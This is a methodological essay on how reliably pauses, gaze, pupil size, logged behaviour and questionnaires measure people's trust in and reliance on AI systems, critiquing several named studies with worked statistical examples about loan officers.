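Error in either of two measures makes the correlation between them look weaker. If the errors are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that officers' trust affects both their pauses and their ratings, and that the true correlation between the two is .50. If pauses have a reliability of .40 and ratings .80, the observed correlation will be about .50 × √(.40 × .80) = .28. A researcher might conclude from this weak correlation that pauses reveal a separate, hidden kind of trust, even though the same trust affects both measures and pauses are just a noisy measure of it.

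*Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) gives the low reliability of behavioural tests as one of two reasons for the common finding that questionnaires and behavioural tests of the same quality, such as self-control, empathy or willingness to take risks, correlate on average at only 0 to .20. Many of the behavioural tests began as experiments that produce the same effect in nearly everyone, so the reliability paradox applies to them.

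But unreliability can't fully explain the weak correlations. With the reliabilities in the example, even an observed correlation of .20 implies a true correlation of only about .35. Dang and colleagues add that some behavioural tests are reliable and still correlate weakly with questionnaires, and that correcting for error does not always help.

The correction can also distinguish closely related measures from unrelated ones. Hedge and colleagues compared several tests that are all supposed to measure how well people control their responses. The correlation between two tests of stopping a response rose from .52 to .90 after correction, so noise had been hiding a close relation. The correlation between the flanker and Stroop costs rose only from .14 to .25. A hierarchical model of the same data puts it at −.06 and favours no relation, so these two costs may have little in common.

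Random error cannot turn a positive relation into a negative one, except by chance in small samples. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people rated how well they keep track of their own thinking. The questionnaire was reliable by the usual standard, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently people answer related questions) of .86. Yet people who rated themselves higher tended to be worse at judging their own answers on a reasoning test. The questionnaire probably measured something other than the ability it asked about, such as confidence.

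Dang and colleagues' second reason is that the two kinds of measure involve different processes. A test records how people perform in one unusual situation, typically when they are trying their best, while a questionnaire asks how they usually behave across many situations. For example, people with manipulative or callous personalities describe themselves as less empathetic but do about as well as others on reliable tests of empathy, so they seem able to empathise but not inclined to. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) similarly points out that even a questionnaire about the past four weeks covers far more behaviour than a single laboratory session.

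The loan officer's trust rating might likewise reflect months of using the system, while the pauses come from one afternoon of difficult applications. Extra trials that afternoon, however many, would not make the two measures agree fully.

### What studies of AI report

Few studies of people working with AI seem to report how reliable their behavioural scores are. A brief, unsystematic search found no estimates for gaze or hesitation latency, though a more thorough one might find some. Part of the reason is that, as Raees and Papangelis note, researchers often measure reliance in one-off interactions. Without a second session, researchers can't calculate a retest correlation, but they could still calculate a split-half correlation from the data they have.

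Researchers are more used to checking the reliability of questionnaires than of behavioral measures. Tang and colleagues, for instance, report alphas of .62 to .91 for their personality scales and .70 for a scale of trust in other people. For the eye tracker, they report an average error of less than 0.8 degrees. That figure shows how accurately the camera located people's gaze, but not whether the same person would watch the instruments as much on another day.

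Reliability estimates from neighbouring fields vary widely. In *Openness to experience predicts eye movement behavior during scene viewing*, 121 people looked freely at pictures, and the split-half reliability of basic scores such as fixation length was .97 or .98. These high figures come from one session and describe how people's eyes move in general. A score for how much more often someone checks an AI after it makes a mistake would be a difference between two conditions, and could be far less reliable.

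The closest evidence on the repeatability of reliance measures concerns human advice. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024), 39 people predicted the outcomes of 153 lotteries in each of two sessions two weeks apart. Before each choice, they saw the true odds and a video of an adviser, who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. Test-retest reliability was below .50 for how often people followed the advice, .61 for overall accuracy, and .52 for the tendency to keep a strategy after a win.

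Karvelis and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of how people learn whom to trust, but most of its estimates were no more repeatable. When they simulated people who followed the model exactly, they could recover the original settings only imperfectly, so much of the unreliability came from measurement noise. Some of the rest may be real change in how people felt about advice. Participants also did the task once in a brain scanner and once with electrodes on their scalp, which may have made their behaviour less consistent than if they had done it at a desk both times.

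Many studies of automation use far fewer than 153 trials. *Transparent systems, opaque results* measured how often people complied with an automated adviser on eight trials with correct advice and four with wrong advice. On average, participants followed the wrong advice 68% of the time. For a person whose long-run rate is 68%, a score based on four trials has a standard error of 23 percentage points. If people's true rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the four-trial score would have a reliability of about .47 and the eight-trial score about .68.

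The study reports a correlation of .45 between trust and compliance and emphasises that nearly 80% of the variation in compliance is not due to trust. Some of that 80% is probably measurement error. If the reliabilities were .70 for compliance and .80 for the trust ratings, the corrected correlation would be .60, and trust would account for 36% of the variation instead of 20%, with most of the variation still due to other causes.

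Small samples make it even harder to detect a true correlation with an unreliable measure. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 military aviators over four trials and found that trust ratings did not predict how much they used automation. Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour. But if measurement error reduced a true correlation of .50 to .28, a simple comparison of 17 people would detect it only about one time in five.

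*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It treats repeated workplace decisions made with AI advice as a psychological test and analyses them with test developers' methods. The test measures how well people decide with that advice, not how much they trust it, but researchers could develop a test of reliance in the same way.

### Comparing groups

Low reliability makes differences between separate groups harder to detect. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) argues that researchers sometimes miss this because they confuse comparing separate groups with comparing the same people under different conditions. If the same officers work both with and without the AI system, researchers compare each officer with themselves, and stable differences between officers largely cancel out. If researchers compare separate groups, random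 error widens the spread of scores in each group, which multiplies the standardised difference by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of .40, a study needs 2.5 times as many people to detect the same effect as it would with a perfectly reliable measure.

This calculation compares a noisy measure with an error-free version of the same measure. It does not follow that the more reliable of two signals is always better for an experiment. Suppose that an AI system lengthens two kinds of pause by 200 milliseconds each, and that both contain the same amount of error:

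| | Pause A | Pause B |
|---|---|---|
| True differences between people (SD) | 100 ms | 600 ms |
| Error (SD) | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Reliability | .10 | .80 |
| Standardised effect of the AI system | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| People per group for 80% power | About 40 | About 180 |

Pause A is nearly useless for ranking officers but much better for detecting the system's effect, because officers' scores on it vary less. A poor retest correlation is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a randomised experiment that found a clear difference in pauses. Researchers planning such an experiment should estimate the total spread of scores and use more trials to reduce measurement error.

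### Judging one user

An employer who wants to know which officers trust an AI system too much needs an accurate score for each officer, and averaging across people can't remove the error in one person's score. Suppose an officer's measured pauses are one standard deviation shorter than average. If scores follow a normal distribution and have a reliability of .80, there is a 98% chance that the officer's usual pauses are shorter than average. If the reliability is .40, the chance is 79%. At that lower reliability, about one in five officers with this score would usually pause longer than average, and the employer would be wrong about them even if short pauses were a perfect sign of trust.

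Sorting people into two types requires a very large difference between the types. Karvelis and Diaconescu cite a threshold of 1.66 standard deviations for a test that correctly identifies at least 80% of each type. Psychologists call a difference of 0.8 large. If officers who trust the system too much truly differed from the rest by 2 standard deviations, an error-free measure could classify 84% of officers correctly. With a reliability of .40, the measured difference would shrink to 1.26 standard deviations, and the measure could classify only about 74% correctly.

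Following one officer over time avoids comparisons with other people, and Dang and colleagues suggest that measures with low reliability may still be useful for this. They cite a study in which people's momentary performance on a self-control test predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, although differences between people on the same test did not predict who snacked.

In a less encouraging study, *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations*, people repeated two tests of self-control in daily life. Changes in a person's error rate on one test were barely correlated with changes on the other (.08 and .12), and no correlation with changes in self-reports was larger than .10 in size. A change from one month to the next is also a difference score, so it contains error from both months. To interpret a longer pause as a loss of trust, an employer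 would need to know how much the same officer's pauses vary when the system has not changed.

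## Whether a signal reflects trust or something else

An officer who pauses longer than colleagues every week may distrust the AI system or may just be a slow reader. Difficult applications, a heavy workload, low confidence, surprise and fatigue can also lengthen a pause. A researcher who sees only the pause has to infer its cause.

### From a pause back to its cause

Suppose that the loan officer distrusts the system's recommendation in 20% of cases. The officer hesitates in 60% of those cases and in 30% of the rest. In 100 applications, that gives:

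| | Hesitates | Doesn't hesitate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the recommendation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Doesn't distrust it | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Distrust doubles the chance of hesitation, but only 12 of the 36 hesitations occur with distrust. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

chance of distrust, given hesitation = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 1/3

The hesitation still raises the chance of distrust from 20% to 33%. For nine in ten hesitations to reflect distrust, however, the officer would have to hesitate in fewer than 2% of the cases where they don't distrust the AI.

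A second signal helps only if it has different causes. Suppose the officer's pupils also widen in 60% of cases with distrust and 30% of cases without it. If the two signals are otherwise unrelated, seeing both raises the chance of distrust from one in three to one in two. But difficult applications can both lengthen pauses and widen pupils. If the two signals always occurred together, seeing both would leave the chance at one in three.

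Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed how easily this backward reasoning fails with response times. Other researchers had found that people who gave more to a common pot decided faster, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play a similar game three times, changing only how much each group member received for every unit contributed:

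| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Contribution by the faster half | Contribution by the slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Fast deciders gave less than slow ones when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference in the middle row is not significant. As the drift-diffusion model predicts, people decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option, whichever it is. Likewise, officers will quickly accept the AI's advice if a researcher picks applications on which it is obviously right, and quickly reject it if the researcher picks applications on which it is obviously wrong. Neither result would show that trust or distrust is instinctive.

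Some studies of trust deliberately vary another possible cause of the signal. *PPTP* (2025), which predicts people's trust in a robot partly from physiological signals, used block-building tasks of varying difficulty to examine changes in trust. A harder task can change physiological signals regardless of what people think of the robot. If it also changes their trust ratings, a model could predict the ratings just by detecting difficulty, and would then fail when trust changed for another reason.

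### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The standard way for psychologists to check what a score measures is to test whether it agrees with other measures of the same state (convergent evidence) and agrees less with measures of different states (discriminant evidence). In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that researchers need both, because every test combines the trait it is meant to capture with the method it uses.

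A 1937 study of animals' drives measured hunger and thirst in two ways, with an obstruction box and with an activity wheel. The two measures of hunger correlated at .48, while the wheel's measures of hunger and thirst correlated at .87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on retesting. The wheel scores mostly reflected something specific to that method, such as how much an animal likes to run.

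Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. The invented example below does this for officers' trust and confidence. Trust latency is the time an officer takes to accept or reject a recommendation, and confidence latency is the time an officer takes to judge an application without advice. Faster decisions score higher. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

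| | Trust, questionnaire | Confidence, questionnaire | Trust, latency | Confidence, latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, questionnaire | (.80) | | | |
| Confidence, questionnaire | .35 | (.80) | | |
| Trust, latency | .25 | .40 | (.60) | |
| Confidence, latency | .15 | .45 | .55 | (.60) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Two measures of the same trait should clearly correlate. The two measures of trust do, at .25, and a researcher who had only this number might call the latency validated.
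2. This correlation should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method. It isn't, because the trust latency correlates at .40 with the confidence questionnaire. The pause over advice is a better guide to confidence than to trust.
3. It should also be higher than correlations between different traits measured the same way. It isn't, because the two latencies correlate at .55.
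4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method researchers use. Checking this takes at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation per method.

Confidence does better than trust, but it also fails the third requirement (.45 against .55).

Measurement error affects all these correlations. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating them without that error and formally testing the differences. With the correction from the section on repeatability, the correlation between the two trust measures rises to .36, but the correlation between the trust latency and the confidence questionnaire rises to .58. The two latencies correlate at .92 after correction, so they measure almost the same thing, probably how fast an officer decides in general. A formal test would need about 390 officers to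 detect the difference between the uncorrected correlations of .25 and .40 with 80% power.

Campbell and Fiske complained that researchers often published only fragments of such a matrix, such as one trait measured in two ways. Studies that validate glances by correlating them with trust ratings have this problem, in addition to the circularity described earlier. Dechant and colleagues' mouse study included a second trait, confidence, which predicted trial time better than trust did, so trial time failed the comparison.

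Questionnaires need the same checks. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes a plan to validate the popular Checklist for Trust for use with AI. The plan was to compare scores with measures of related states, such as positive and negative feelings, and to test whether people rate a trustworthy AI higher than an untrustworthy one.

### Ratings and takeovers in a driving study

In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) reported that ratings and behaviour clearly diverged. They showed 42 students videos of an automated car in three sessions. Each session began with ten videos, in which the car always succeeded for half of the students and always failed for the other half. Everyone then watched 20 more, in which the car failed once, four times or six times, depending on the session.

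Each of these videos paused before the car reacted, and the researchers asked whether the student would like to take over. After the car reacted, they asked whether the student wanted to change that answer. The student then answered six questions about trust in the situation.

| Measure | Effect of the car's accuracy | Effect of the first ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six trust questions | p < .001 | p = .34 |
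| Agreement with the car | p = .61 | p = .006 |
| Changed answers | p = .16 | p = .003 |

Students who had first seen ten failures agreed with the car less and changed their answers more. (The abstract reports the opposite for changed answers, but the results section is clear.) Their behaviour seems to have revealed a lingering distrust that did not show up in their ratings.

However, students who had first seen failures and those who had first seen successes did differ in their answers to the most direct question, "I trust the automation in this situation" (p = .045, without correction for testing six questions). Most of the other questions were about other things, such as how risky the situation was and whether the student would have driven better, so averaging all six could easily have hidden a difference in trust.

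The average rating may also have been affected. The published F-value implies a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups of 21, and the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.9, which is as large as the estimated effect on agreement.

The timing of the ratings may also explain the result, as Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge. The students rated their trust after seeing how the car reacted, but said whether they would take over beforehand. If everyone gave a 5 after a success and a 1.5 after a failure, the average would be about 4.8 in the most accurate session and 4.0 in the least accurate, even if nobody had learned how reliable the car was in general. In the experiment, ratings did fall sharply after a failure and rise again after the next success.

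The agreement score is also a doubtful measure of trust, because it counted a wish to take over as agreement if the car then failed. A student who always left the car in control would have scored 95%, 80% and 70% in the three sessions, while one who foresaw every failure would have scored 100% in all three. Students could foresee failures to some extent, because the car failed only in bad weather and rarely succeeded in it. Steady agreement across sessions therefore doesn't show that students were equally willing to rely on the car in each.

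Finally, the students never controlled a car. The behavioural measures were answers to two questions, so the experiment compared two kinds of self-report.

### Pupils and dashboard displays

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Transparency*, had 29 people ride in a simulated automated car with three displays. One showed nothing about the system, a standard one showed information such as speed and navigation, and an enhanced one added the car's planned path and images from its sensors. The researchers correlated pupil size with answers to four questions:

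| Statement | Relation to pupil size |
|---|---|
| The system helps me complete driving tasks | Negative |
| The system's functions are useful | Negative |
| I find the system difficult to use | Positive |
| Understanding the prompts takes considerable effort | None reported as significant |

The paper calls these "subjective trust ratings", but none of the statements mentions trust. The first two are about usefulness and the others are about ease of use. Someone can find a display useful and still distrust the car, so the correlations are not convergent evidence that pupil size measures trust.

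These results might reflect mental effort, which widens the pupils. People who find a system hard to use would then have larger pupils, as the third row suggests. But the paper also describes that question as reverse-scored and interprets the result as a link between larger pupils and greater ease of use, which would contradict the effort explanation. Readers can't tell from the paper which way the scores ran.

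Light may explain part of the pattern, since pupils shrink in brighter light and the paper mentions no control for brightness. If the enhanced display was brighter and people also found it more useful, that alone could produce a negative correlation.

The paper is also inconsistent about the averages. In one passage, the standard display has the highest usefulness ratings (4.3, against 3.6 for the enhanced display), and in another the enhanced display does. It also reports the largest pupils for two different displays. Until Li, Zhou and colleagues resolve these conflicts, the study offers little support for any interpretation of pupil size.

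### An index of "behavioral vulnerability"

Some researchers combine several measures instead of interpreting each one. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, had 120 people complete twelve tasks with responses from a language model. Some responses were neutral, and others appealed to authority, urgency, popular opinion or the common good, at three levels of intensity. The main outcome is a "Behavioral Vulnerability Index":

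index = α₁ × compliance + α₂ × (1 − trust) + α₃ × emotional reactivity

Of the three parts, compliance is reliance, trust is an attitude, and emotion is neither. The paper doesn't give the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃. It describes emotion as a category that software derived from people's written reflections, but doesn't explain how the categories became numbers.

Asif and colleagues define the trust term as the change in people's self-reported trust in AI, and the formula subtracts it from one. If higher values mean that trust rose, people who come to trust a manipulative AI more will seem less vulnerable to it.

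Suppose the three weights are equal and each part runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 on the trust part meaning no change. One person calmly follows every manipulative suggestion, with no change in trust, and scores (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50. Another rejects every suggestion, loses all trust in the AI and gets angry. If anger counts as emotional reactivity, this second person scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and so would be rated more vulnerable than the first despite having resisted.

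An index that combines compliance, trust and emotion can still be useful if people know what went into it. The index averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral responses, so the manipulative wording probably had some effect. But the results section doesn't report the three components separately. Urgent, frightening messages could raise the index by upsetting people who then ignored the advice.

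Asif and colleagues also recorded how long people took to decide after each response appeared. They list this latency as an outcome and as an input to a model of how people influence one another, but they report no result for it and leave it out of the index. The study therefore provides no evidence that manipulation made people hesitate, or that hesitation revealed an influence people did not report.

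The paper gives the correlation between manipulation intensity and the index as .71 in one place and .90 in another, without explaining the difference. Intensity would account for about 50% of the variation in the index at .71 and 81% at .90. The higher figure may come from averages across people, which remove most individual differences and make a correlation look stronger. For example, the twelve published averages for manipulative responses correlate at about .95 with the three intensity levels. If .90 describes individual scores, the index must have a reliability of at least .81, but the paper reports no reliability estimate.

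The main effect size has a similar problem. The published test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies that the type of response explains about 19% of the relevant variation (partial eta squared), but the paper reports 41%.

### Changing trust and nothing else

Random assignment gives defenders of implicit measures a good reply to the objection that pauses have many causes. If researchers change trust and nothing else in a randomly chosen group, and that group pauses longer than a comparison group, then the change in trust caused the longer pauses. The other causes don't matter because they are the same on average in both groups. Pause length also doesn't need to meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements, which, like reliability, concern differences between people.

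It is hard to change trust without changing other mental states. Ayoub and colleagues' ten failure videos may also have bored people or made them suspicious of the study. Varying the information people receive is a milder approach. Kraus, Forster and colleagues, in *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, gave 519 people different information about the reliability and brand of an automated driving system before measuring their trust. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both the actual source of health information and the source named on its label, and found that both affected gaze and physiological signals. Changing only the label keeps the text the same, but the label may still arouse curiosity.

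An experiment with loan officers could go further and hold difficulty and confidence constant. Each trial would have four steps:

1. The officer judges an application alone and rates their confidence.
2. A computer picks one of two AI systems at random, and the screen shows its record. One system was right about 95 of its last 100 applications, the other about 70.
3. The recommendation appears, in the same words whichever system gives it, and the clock starts.
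4. The officer makes a final decision, which affects their pay. Nobody learns the correct answers until the end.

Researchers can keep the records truthful by building two systems that differ in accuracy and using only applications on which both give the same recommendation. Because the computer picks the system unpredictably, and only after the first step, the difficulty of the applications and the officer's initial confidence and fatigue can differ between systems only by chance. Researchers should not control for the officer's confidence after the advice, because greater trust in the system may have raised it.

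Researchers who use pauses to measure an officer's trust in a system should analyse recommendations that match the officer's first judgment separately from those that don't. When an officer trusts the system, its agreement makes a decision easier, but its disagreement is harder to dismiss. Trust could therefore shorten pauses when the system agrees and lengthen them when it disagrees, so the average pause might show no effect.

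Two other explanations, attention and surprise, need their own checks. A record of 70 out of 100 may attract attention as a warning, so some trials should show an equally striking notice unrelated to trust, such as a maintenance date. Surprise is harder to exclude, because officers may be more surprised when the better system contradicts them. A separate group could rate their trust, surprise and workload on the same trials, so that the questions don't affect the main group's pauses. If only trust differs, and the estimates for surprise and workload are precise enough to rule out all but small differences, the causal interpretation is strong.

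Such an experiment need not be large. Suppose that low trust lengthens pauses by 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds between officers, and that each officer's pauses vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1,000 milliseconds. With 40 trials per system, about 50 officers would give 80% power to detect the effect.

Even a clear result would show only that distrust can lengthen a pause. It would not show that a long pause usually means distrust, which also depends on how strongly other causes affect pauses. Researchers should therefore vary difficulty in the same experiment. Suppose that they find these rates of hesitation:

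| | Easy application | Hard application |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted system | 20% | 55% |
| Distrusted system | 35% | 70% |

Distrust raises the rate of hesitation by 15 percentage points for both easy and hard applications, but difficulty raises it by 35 points. In a bank where officers distrust 20% of recommendations and half of all applications are hard, only 26% of hesitations would involve distrust, which is little more than the 20% rate across all decisions. Among easy applications alone, the figure would be 30%.

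## How well the signals predict what people do

A bank could make use of the loan officers' pauses without knowing what causes them. If officers who hesitate today accept more of the AI system's mistakes tomorrow, the bank can check their decisions more closely, whether they hesitate out of distrust, tiredness or slow reading. Researchers who say that a signal "predicts" something, however, may mean any of three things:

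| What the signal predicts | Example | Use of a good prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A trust rating | How the officer will rate the system from one to seven | Estimating people's answers without interrupting them |
| Reliance | Whether the officer will accept the next recommendation | Forecasting behaviour |
| Acceptance of errors | Whether the officer will accept a recommendation that is wrong | Forecasting mistakes |

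Predictions go beyond self-report only when they are about whether people rely on a system or accept its errors, and only if researchers observe that behaviour. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people rated their trust in an automated system and, on an 11-point scale, how much they had relied on it. People who reported more trust generally reported more reliance, but both measures are self-reports.

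### Trust ratings as a predictor of reliance

Instead of measuring pauses or glances, researchers can ask people how much they trust the system. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed how well such ratings predict dependence, their word for reliance in the broad sense. On average, the correlation across people was "quite low", and *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which Wickens co-wrote, adds that it was not significant. Patton and Wickens also found that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence.

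These two results answer different questions, as an invented example with three officers shows:

| Officer | Trust in a system that is right 70% of the time | Recommendations accepted | Trust in a system that is right 90% of the time | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60% | 5 | 70% |
| B | 4 | 50% | 6 | 60% |
| C | 5 | 60% | 7 | 70% |

With either system, trust and acceptance are uncorrelated across the officers, but every officer trusts the better system more and accepts more of its recommendations. A researcher who knew only that trust and acceptance rise together could wrongly expect officer C to accept more recommendations than officer A.

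Ratings may change more than behaviour for several reasons. Kohn and colleagues describe operators as reluctant to switch between automatic and manual control, so their trust may fall for some time before they take over. On difficult problems, people may also trust an aid less because it makes more mistakes, but depend on it more because they can't solve the problems alone. In the second experiment in *Transparent systems*, however, people steering a simulated ship away from collisions followed the aid less on harder problems, apparently because its mistakes had reduced their trust.

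Measurement error may contribute too. When researchers compare separate groups, an effect of the same true size will look twice as large on trust ratings with a reliability of .80 as on a measure of dependence with a reliability of .20.

### Recent studies that measured both

A reliability as low as .20 is realistic. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to judge from grades and background data whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for every student and was wrong about four of them. People's reported trust correlated at .25 with how often they agreed with the AI. Half the participants first answered alone, and among them reported trust also correlated at .25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing. Trust ratings thus accounted for about 6% of the variation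 in either measure.

Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct constructs. They are distinct by definition, but the low correlation between them (.25) is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems, because the measure of reliance contains a lot of random error. The published averages imply that people accepted about 82% of the AI's correct predictions and 51% of its wrong ones. With only 15 decisions per person, chance alone would then give people's agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 12.5. The agreement rate therefore has a reliability of only about .25, or somewhat more if some students were much harder to judge than others. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .80, correcting for error in both measures raises the correlation to about .56.

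In the same experiment, people who first answered alone had almost 60% higher odds of accepting a wrong prediction than people who saw the AI's answer immediately. Their trust ratings were also slightly higher overall, by about 0.16 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.38). Trust may well have risen along with reliance, so the apparent dissociation between them may not be real.

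*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports a much more precise null result. Its second experiment, which included the trust game, had 2,400 participants in six countries. The amounts people sent to the most and least humanlike chatbots differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the data rule out a difference as large as 0.2. Self-reported trust did not change significantly overall either, so the two measures agreed.

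Ratings did change within countries. Brazilians reported more trust when the chatbot was more humanlike, and Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the humanlike versions. The paper describes these changes only for self-reported trust, but they are weak evidence that ratings and money diverged. The paper calls the country results exploratory, and it compared three humanlike versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those 108 comparisons would be significant by chance. The results are also averages, so they don't show whether the people who reported more trust sent more money.

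In another experiment, people's behaviour changed but their trust ratings did not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people completed 300 trials in which they judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. They answered, saw an automated aid's answer and could then change their own. The aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell in the same steps for the other half. Over the session, the rate at which people switched answers rose by about 10 percentage points with the improving aid and fell by about 15 with the declining one. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Trust ratings, which people gave every ten trials, stayed about the same in both groups.

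Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. However, the switch rate can rise with an aid's accuracy even if people treat the aid the same way throughout. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, while one that is right half the time also disagrees with them when they are right. People tend to be surer of their right answers, so they may switch less often with the less accurate aid.

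Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone. When an aid disagrees with them, they switch 40% of the time if their first answer was wrong and 25% of the time if it was right. They will then switch in 40% of disagreements with a perfect aid and about 30% of disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, without any change in attitude. Holland and colleagues observed roughly this change in switch rate. Their participants apparently got no feedback on their answers, which would explain why their trust ratings stayed flat.

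### What 73% accuracy means

Many researchers train computer models to classify people's trust from bodily signals. In a laboratory study of health information, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 40 people read 12 texts each and rate their trust in them. They split the ratings at the median into "high" and "low" and trained models to tell the two apart. The best model was right 73% of the time.

That model used only gaze. The best model that also used heart rate, sweating and skin temperature reached 72%, and none of the bodily signals correlated significantly with trust when the researchers tested them one by one.

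The researchers split the ratings at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time. The gaze model's 73% accuracy is better than that, but it is the best of 20 results. The researchers tried ten kinds of model, each with and without the bodily signals, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 73%, with a median of 68%. The highest of many results is usually partly due to luck, so the same model would probably be slightly less accurate on new data.

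The model would also be less useful where distrust is rare. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 officers distrust the AI system, and the model classifies 73% of each group correctly. It will flag 73 officers who distrust the system and 243 who don't, so only 23% of the flagged officers will distrust it. A model that never flagged anyone would be right 90% of the time but would miss every officer who distrusts the system.

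Sun, Ma and colleagues avoided a common source of inflated accuracy by testing each model on a person whose data it had not been trained on. People differ consistently in how they read, and a model can learn to identify them. For example, if gaze were unrelated to trust, but half of the participants gave every text a high rating and the other half gave every text a low one, a model trained on 11 texts from each person could identify that person's reading style and predict the twelfth rating perfectly. The same model would do no better than chance on a new person.

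The researchers recorded gaze on the part of the screen where people entered their ratings, and people who reported less trust looked around that area more. If the model used this gaze data, it partly detected how people fill in a trust questionnaire, and it would do worse in an office, where there is no questionnaire on the screen.

Sun, Ma and colleagues suggest that such signals could help verify people's trust and reveal discrepancies between what they report and how they respond. A model trained on trust ratings is badly suited to this, as is gaze validated against ratings, because the accuracy of both is measured by how closely they match people's answers. Even a perfectly accurate model would miss every influence that the questionnaire misses.

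### Predictions for new users

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, also tested their models on people left out of the training data. In their experiment, 54 people each judged 12 factual claims as true or false. They had no AI advice on four claims, correct advice on four and wrong advice on four. The models used eye movements and pupil size to predict how much mental effort people reported, how confident they felt and whether they answered correctly.

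Most of the models that used only eye tracking predicted whether people answered correctly with about 79% accuracy. A model that always predicted a correct answer would do just as well, because people answered about 79% of the claims correctly. The researchers still conclude that eye tracking predicts correctness relatively reliably.

The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives .50 and perfect prediction gives 1. The models that used only eye tracking had AUCs from .49 to .62.

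When the AI's advice about a claim was wrong, people agreed with it 18% of the time. Each claim had only two possible answers, so an incorrect answer in these cases meant agreeing with the AI. Models trained on eye-tracking data from these claims had AUCs between .46 and .61, so gaze was at best a weak predictor of who would accept an error.

The AI may not have caused most of these errors. People got 22% of the claims wrong without advice, which is not significantly different from 18%. A model that perfectly predicted accepted errors in this experiment might therefore mainly have identified people who would have been wrong without the AI.

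### Logged behaviour and planted errors

Researchers can also study accepted errors by planting mistakes in an AI's answers and counting how many survive in people's work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 people, whose clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting they recorded in three tasks:

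- **Quiz:** People ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with a language model that defended a wrong ranking and once without it. Their overreliance score was based on how much worse they did with the model.
- **Article summary:** The model's summary contained 11 errors, and the score was the share that people kept.
- **Trip planning:** The model gave 20 pieces of false information about a visit to Copenhagen, and the score was again the share that people kept.

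Of these, the quiz score comes closest to measuring influence, because it compares each person's work with and without the model. But it is the difference between two single attempts, so it probably contains a lot of error.

Liu and colleagues divided the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, had a computer group similar segments, and looked for groups that came from people with high or low scores. They describe five patterns:

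| What people did | Task | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted five or six long passages a minute without editing them | Trip planning | High |
| Began by reading the task page carefully | Article summary, trip planning | Low |
| Went back to the model's answer for every ranking decision | Quiz | High |
| Scrolled quickly to prominent places and copied or pasted large blocks | Article summary | High |
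| Paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chat | Quiz | High |

Two of these patterns hardly count as predictions because they are the overreliance itself, recorded slightly earlier. Someone who pastes long passages of a model's text without editing them will keep any errors they contain. Careful reading at the start is a more interesting sign because it usually comes before people have accepted anything, so a system could still warn those who skip it. But it may just identify people who work carefully.

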